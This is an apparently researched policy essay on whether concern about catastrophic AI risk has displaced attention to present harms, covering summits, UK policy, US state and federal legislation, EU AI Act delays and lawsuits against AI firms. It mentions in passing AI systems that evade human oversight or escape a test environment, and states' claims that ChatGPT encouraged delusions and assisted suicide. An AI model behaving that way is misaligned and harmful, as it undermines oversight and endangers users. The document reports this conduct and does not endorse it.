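South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. The wider agenda did not have to weaken the original focus on catastrophic risk, since sixteen companies made their most specific promises on that subject up to that point.

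At the Paris summit, catastrophic risk lost ground, mostly to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He also promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias, and he prioritized neither extinction risk nor discrimination.

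About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which covered jobs and energy use. These present-harm subjects took up part of the agenda that catastrophic risk had filled at Bletchley. This gives modest support to the reverse worry, that attention to present harms crowds out catastrophic risk, because the statement committed its signatories to little on jobs or energy use. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

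India organised the New Delhi summit around development and access to AI, and only one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. India has few frontier AI companies and hundreds of millions of people who could benefit from AI in their own languages, so its priorities would probably have differed from Britain's regardless of the debate about extinction. The companies' promise on languages concerns a present harm, since a chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may give worse advice in Tamil. It could also reduce misuse, because safeguards trained mainly in English sometimes fail in other languages.

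The host changed every time the summits' emphasis did, so the summits are weak evidence about whether the two concerns compete. Technical work on severe risks also moved to a less public setting. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, which still meets. Its members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which omits the word "safety". They discussed testing methods before the New Delhi summit and again in Seoul in July 2026. Catastrophic risk lost much of its publicity at the summits but kept this specialist forum, while the institutes have no equivalent forum for discrimination.

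### Loss of control returns

British ministers began to emphasise loss of control again in the autumn of 2026, which offers a chance to see whether more attention to that risk means less attention to present harms. On 12 October the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the country was crossing into the age of superintelligence. His list of government actions began with measures against social harms, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on serious incidents involving AI agents and on systems that evade human oversight.

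On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must stay in control of AI. He quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also credited Sunak with founding the institute. Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and using AI for good, none of which mentions discrimination.

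The latest UK funding is hard to classify as work on either present harms or catastrophic risk. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Keeping a hospital running during a cyber attack protects today's patients, whether or not it also helps prevent a catastrophe. Burnham's announcement followed an attack on the department that pays welfare benefits, and he thought AI tools had probably enabled that attack. In this case, a present harm strengthened the argument for work on severe risks.

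The government has also continued to pursue growth. Earlier in 2026 it moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, and set up a taskforce at the centre of government to pursue AI's benefits for prosperity and public services. Ministers have added loss of control to their programme without visibly giving up their work on children and intimate images. The institute still does not work on discrimination, just as it did not when ministers were dismissing the doomsayers.

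## Which AI risks have reached the law

American states have passed far more laws on present AI harms than on catastrophic risk. They enacted 144 of 1,208 AI bills in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Only two of these laws, in California and New York, are mainly about catastrophic risk from frontier models.

| What the law does | Laws enacted in 2025 | Share |
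|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Regulates companies that develop or use AI, including the two frontier laws | 28 | 19% |
| Imposes no requirements, for example by setting up a study group | 27 | 19% |
| Regulates only the government's own use of AI | 22 | 15% |

The states had passed 99 AI laws in 2024, so the total rose by 43 even without the two frontier laws. The states' record is plainly at odds with one premise of the distraction argument as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, that political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

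The totals are a poor measure of importance, since a law against sharing sexual deepfakes and a law covering every major AI developer each count once. We also can't tell from them how many laws on present harms the states would have passed if nobody had warned of extinction.

Some present harms have reached state law much more than others. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The 109 include 14 on companion chatbots or similar products and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. But the paper also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms.

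### Why Colorado weakened its discrimination law

The main example is Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed the law, then greatly reduced its scope in 2026. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists it as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

Catastrophic-risk legislation can't have displaced Colorado's law on AI discrimination, because the state has not passed any. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as having frontier laws. Business opposition is a better explanation. Only a few companies build frontier models, but thousands use software to choose employees or borrowers, so a broad discrimination law draws opposition from many more businesses. Texas legislators likewise removed many of the private-sector requirements from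 a broad AI bill in 2025. The federal government also put pressure on Colorado, and President Trump criticised its law by name in a December 2025 executive order.

### What federal documents cover

Federal attention is more evenly divided. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. It uses classifications by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had checked each document for 24 risks. A document counted as covering a risk only if it addressed the risk itself, and coverage counted as "good" only if the document described specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

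| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
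| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, which gives critics some support. But almost the same number cover each of the two well, and fraud ranks above both. Loss of control in the strict sense, where an AI system pursues its own goals, ranks near the bottom. The figures combine six years, so they don't show whether discrimination received relatively less attention after the warnings of 2023.

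Labour risks get very little attention. The figure for inequality and worse jobs is low, and only 16 documents mention AI devaluing human effort, none of which covers it well. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* also found this risk among the three least covered in a wider set of more than 950 documents. Concern about extinction probably doesn't explain the neglect, because fraud and privacy are also present harms and got much more coverage.

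These counts measure what officials and legislators wrote about more than what they enacted. In the wider dataset, MIT found that 43% of the documents classed as binding law had been enacted and 46% were defunct. MIT's *AI Governance Map* also reports that the model misapplied one of the most common categories, "governance failure", so the other figures may contain errors too.

The dataset leaves out most general laws that also apply to AI. A bank that turns down borrowers because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a person or a program makes the decision. No equally old law deals with a developer that loses control of its model. The figures therefore understate legal protection against present harms, probably more than they understate protection against catastrophe.

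### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. He required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He also told agencies to act on fraud, privacy, discrimination in housing and hiring, and the effects of AI on workers. Joy Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive", although she complained that same month that talk of existential harm diverts legislators' attention.

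An executive order could easily include both concerns because a president doesn't need floor time in Congress to issue one. Much of the work on the two concerns also fell to different departments. The Commerce Department, for example, handled reports on large models, while the Labor Department wrote principles for employers. Agencies had limited staff and tight deadlines, but a housing official working on tenant screening would not otherwise have been testing whether models could help make bioweapons.

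Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The repeal weakened protections against both catastrophic risks and present harms, because companies no longer had to report their tests and agencies no longer had the order's instructions on civil rights and labour. In April the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on the government's own use of AI, but still told agencies to test systems that could seriously affect people.

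The lack of a statute for either group mattered more than the fact that they shared an executive order. Opponents of either part can bring down a joint measure, but Trump disliked both parts and could have revoked two orders as easily as one.

Campaigners against sexual deepfakes won a federal law in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators from both parties sponsored it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. No comparable federal statute covers catastrophic risk, although Babwah Brennen reports that the administration has recently restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds.

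### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's rules on the most powerful models took effect on time, but legislators postponed the main rules on discrimination and similar harms. This looks more like crowding out than anything in American law does.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and put the strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing. The European Parliament and member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In practice, systemic risks include biological weapons and loss of control, as well as large-scale manipulation.

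Joanna Bryson had suspected that the extinction statement was an attempt to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. If so, the attempt failed, since negotiators kept the rules on high-risk uses in the deal they reached in December 2023. In the final weeks of talks, France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules on general-purpose models rather than the rules on high-risk uses, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

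The delays came later, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
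| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

Job applicants rejected by biased software therefore have to wait sixteen months longer for the new protections. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it complies with the law. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

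Missing standards can't fully explain the difference, because general-purpose models had no standards either. For those models, the Commission relied on a code of practice drafted by outside experts. But a code for a few dozen developers is much easier to write than standards for every bank, school and employer that uses AI. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk, so work on powerful models may have taken staff time from the high-risk rules. I have seen no evidence that it did, and outside bodies were responsible for writing the standards.

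Industry pressure also mattered. Law firm Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) says the Commission acted after repeated complaints about late standards and the cost of complying. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. The Commission refused at first, then proposed in November to delay only the high-risk rules. The companies had not offered to accept one set in exchange for the other, and catastrophic-risk groups had nothing to gain from the delay.

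Digital-rights groups opposed the postponement, but it did not satisfy critics who consider the Act too strict either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU only gave itself more time. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, legislators did not roll back any rules already in force. In the same regulation, they also banned sexual deepfake tools, so people gained protection from one present harm while protections from others were postponed.

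### California's vetoes and signatures

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or similar damage, and be able to shut them down. The state could have sued developers whose models caused such harm.

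The coalition behind SB 1047 included groups from both sides of the supposed divide between present harms and catastrophic risk. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Another was Encode, a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

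Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding month, several of them on deepfakes. A federal judge has since struck down two of the laws on election deepfakes. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for high-risk decisions. His objection resembles the critics' case for regulating actual uses of AI. But AB 2930, a bill that took that approach to discrimination in automated decisions, had failed in the legislature a month earlier after senators narrowed it to employment.

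The same legislature had passed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk, but not the discrimination bill. The governor then vetoed SB 1047. The following year he again had to decide on bills about both present harms and catastrophic risk.

| Bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk, with testing and liability | Vetoed |
| AB 2930 (2024) | Discrimination in automated decisions | Failed in the legislature |
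| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk, with published plans and incident reports | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, with warnings and suicide protocols | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Companion chatbots, with strict limits on children's access | Vetoed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers | Vetoed |

A bill's strictness predicts its fate better than its subject does. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a demanding bill on catastrophic risk, and later signed a milder one, SB 53. He also signed a milder chatbot bill and vetoed a stricter one in the same season. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It does not require them to meet any particular safety standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB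 1047 only lukewarm support.

Legislative time was not much of a limit. California's legislature sends its governor hundreds of bills a year, and in 2025 it passed all four of the bills in the table. A governor may still be willing to defy the technology industry only so often. If so, signing SB 53 could have crowded out AB 1064 or the labour bill by making him less willing to sign them two weeks later. But vetoing SB 1047 the year before had not made him any more favourable to labour.

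Child-safety groups disagreed over how far to restrict chatbots, a dispute unrelated to extinction risk. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it, and backed AB 1064 instead. After AB 1064 was vetoed, its supporters turned it into a proposed ballot initiative, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

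### Chatbot laws and frontier laws in other states

In 2025, California and New York passed the first two companion-chatbot laws and the first two frontier AI laws. If catastrophic risk drew legislators' attention away from present harms, these states should have neglected chatbots. However, both are large states run by Democrats with an unusual interest in technology, so they may regulate more of everything.

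Chatbot laws then spread much faster than frontier laws. Twelve states had them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Three of the laws were in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. Ten of the twelve states have no frontier law. Republicans control many of the states that acted in 2026, and their bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight.

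Illinois was the only state to add a frontier law in 2026. Its law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring independent audits of some large developers. Illinois already had a law on discrimination by AI in employment, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since January 2026. Connecticut's legislators passed a companion-chatbot law but adopted only one provision from the frontier laws, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

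More laws are likely. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that California enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas of people in 2026. CCIA, a trade association for technology firms, objects to the growing number of different state rules and wants a single national approach.

### The fight over federal override

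Technology companies have sought that national approach since 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The ban threatened almost every kind of state AI law, which united groups that rarely campaigned together. Child-safety organisations, unions and catastrophic-risk groups all opposed it, along with 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. She abandoned it after child-safety groups said the exemption was too weak.

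This was the clearest case of the two concerns helping each other politically. A state frontier law survived because people who cared about children or country musicians defended the states' right to legislate, and laws protecting those groups survived because people worried about catastrophic risk defended it too. The vote margin overstates the two camps' strength, because once the compromise had collapsed, even senators who favoured the ban had little reason to vote for it.

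In December Trump tried again by executive order. He created a task force to sue states over AI laws he considered too burdensome, and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But he said federal law should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure. That gave child-safety groups less reason to defend state laws on frontier AI or discrimination.

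Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have shaped what states did next. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 a year earlier, and the laws had shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. But he says children and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. If the order had an effect, it favoured one present harm over discrimination and catastrophic risk.

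In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that proposed a more direct trade. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would most clearly block state laws on frontier AI. How many state laws on present harms it would also block depends on how courts interpret "development", since a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child could also affect how a company trains it.

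Neither side was happy with the offer. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their reasons differed, but catastrophic-risk campaigners did not readily accept the loss of state protections in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk.

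Senators were negotiating a stronger version by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. A campaigner who thinks extinction is likely might well accept that bargain, while one who relies on a state law against biased hiring software probably would not. The coalition of 2025 is most likely to split over an offer like this.

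On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

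The episode supports the critics' suspicion that a company can use worry about catastrophe to seek relief from other rules. But catastrophic-risk advocates led the complaints, which suggests that their interests differ from the company's. No federal override had passed by 1 December 2026, when CCIA was still asking for a national approach.

Lack of legislative time constrains Congress much more than it constrains the states. Congress passes few technology laws, so its members tend to put many demands into one large bill. A group left out of that bill may wait years for another, and would lose the state laws it supports in the meantime if the bill overrode them. Crowding out is therefore a more serious danger in a federal package than in any of the state cases, although it has not yet happened at the federal level.

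### Enforcement through consumer law

State attorneys general are suing OpenAI without waiting for new AI laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

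The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, has been looking at a wider range of conduct. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

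The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not depend on whether a danger is present or catastrophic. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work and they don't, it may have deceived them, whether the failure helped a fraudster or let a model escape its test environment. The same investigators can therefore pursue both kinds of failure, but a large inquiry into safety incidents could take lawyers away from ordinary fraud cases.

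Frontier laws could make this kind of enforcement easier. California's SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and investigators can compare a company's conduct, including conduct that harmed ordinary users, with the framework it published. Evidence from a lawsuit over a teenager's death might also reveal weaknesses in testing that matter for more dangerous models.

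Consumer law is much better suited to present harms, though. A court can order compensation for a family or make a company change its chatbot, but damages are little use after a catastrophe. The suits and inquiries could push developers to build better safeguards, or they could lead developers to advertise their safeguards less, since a company that makes no promises about safety is harder to accuse of deception.
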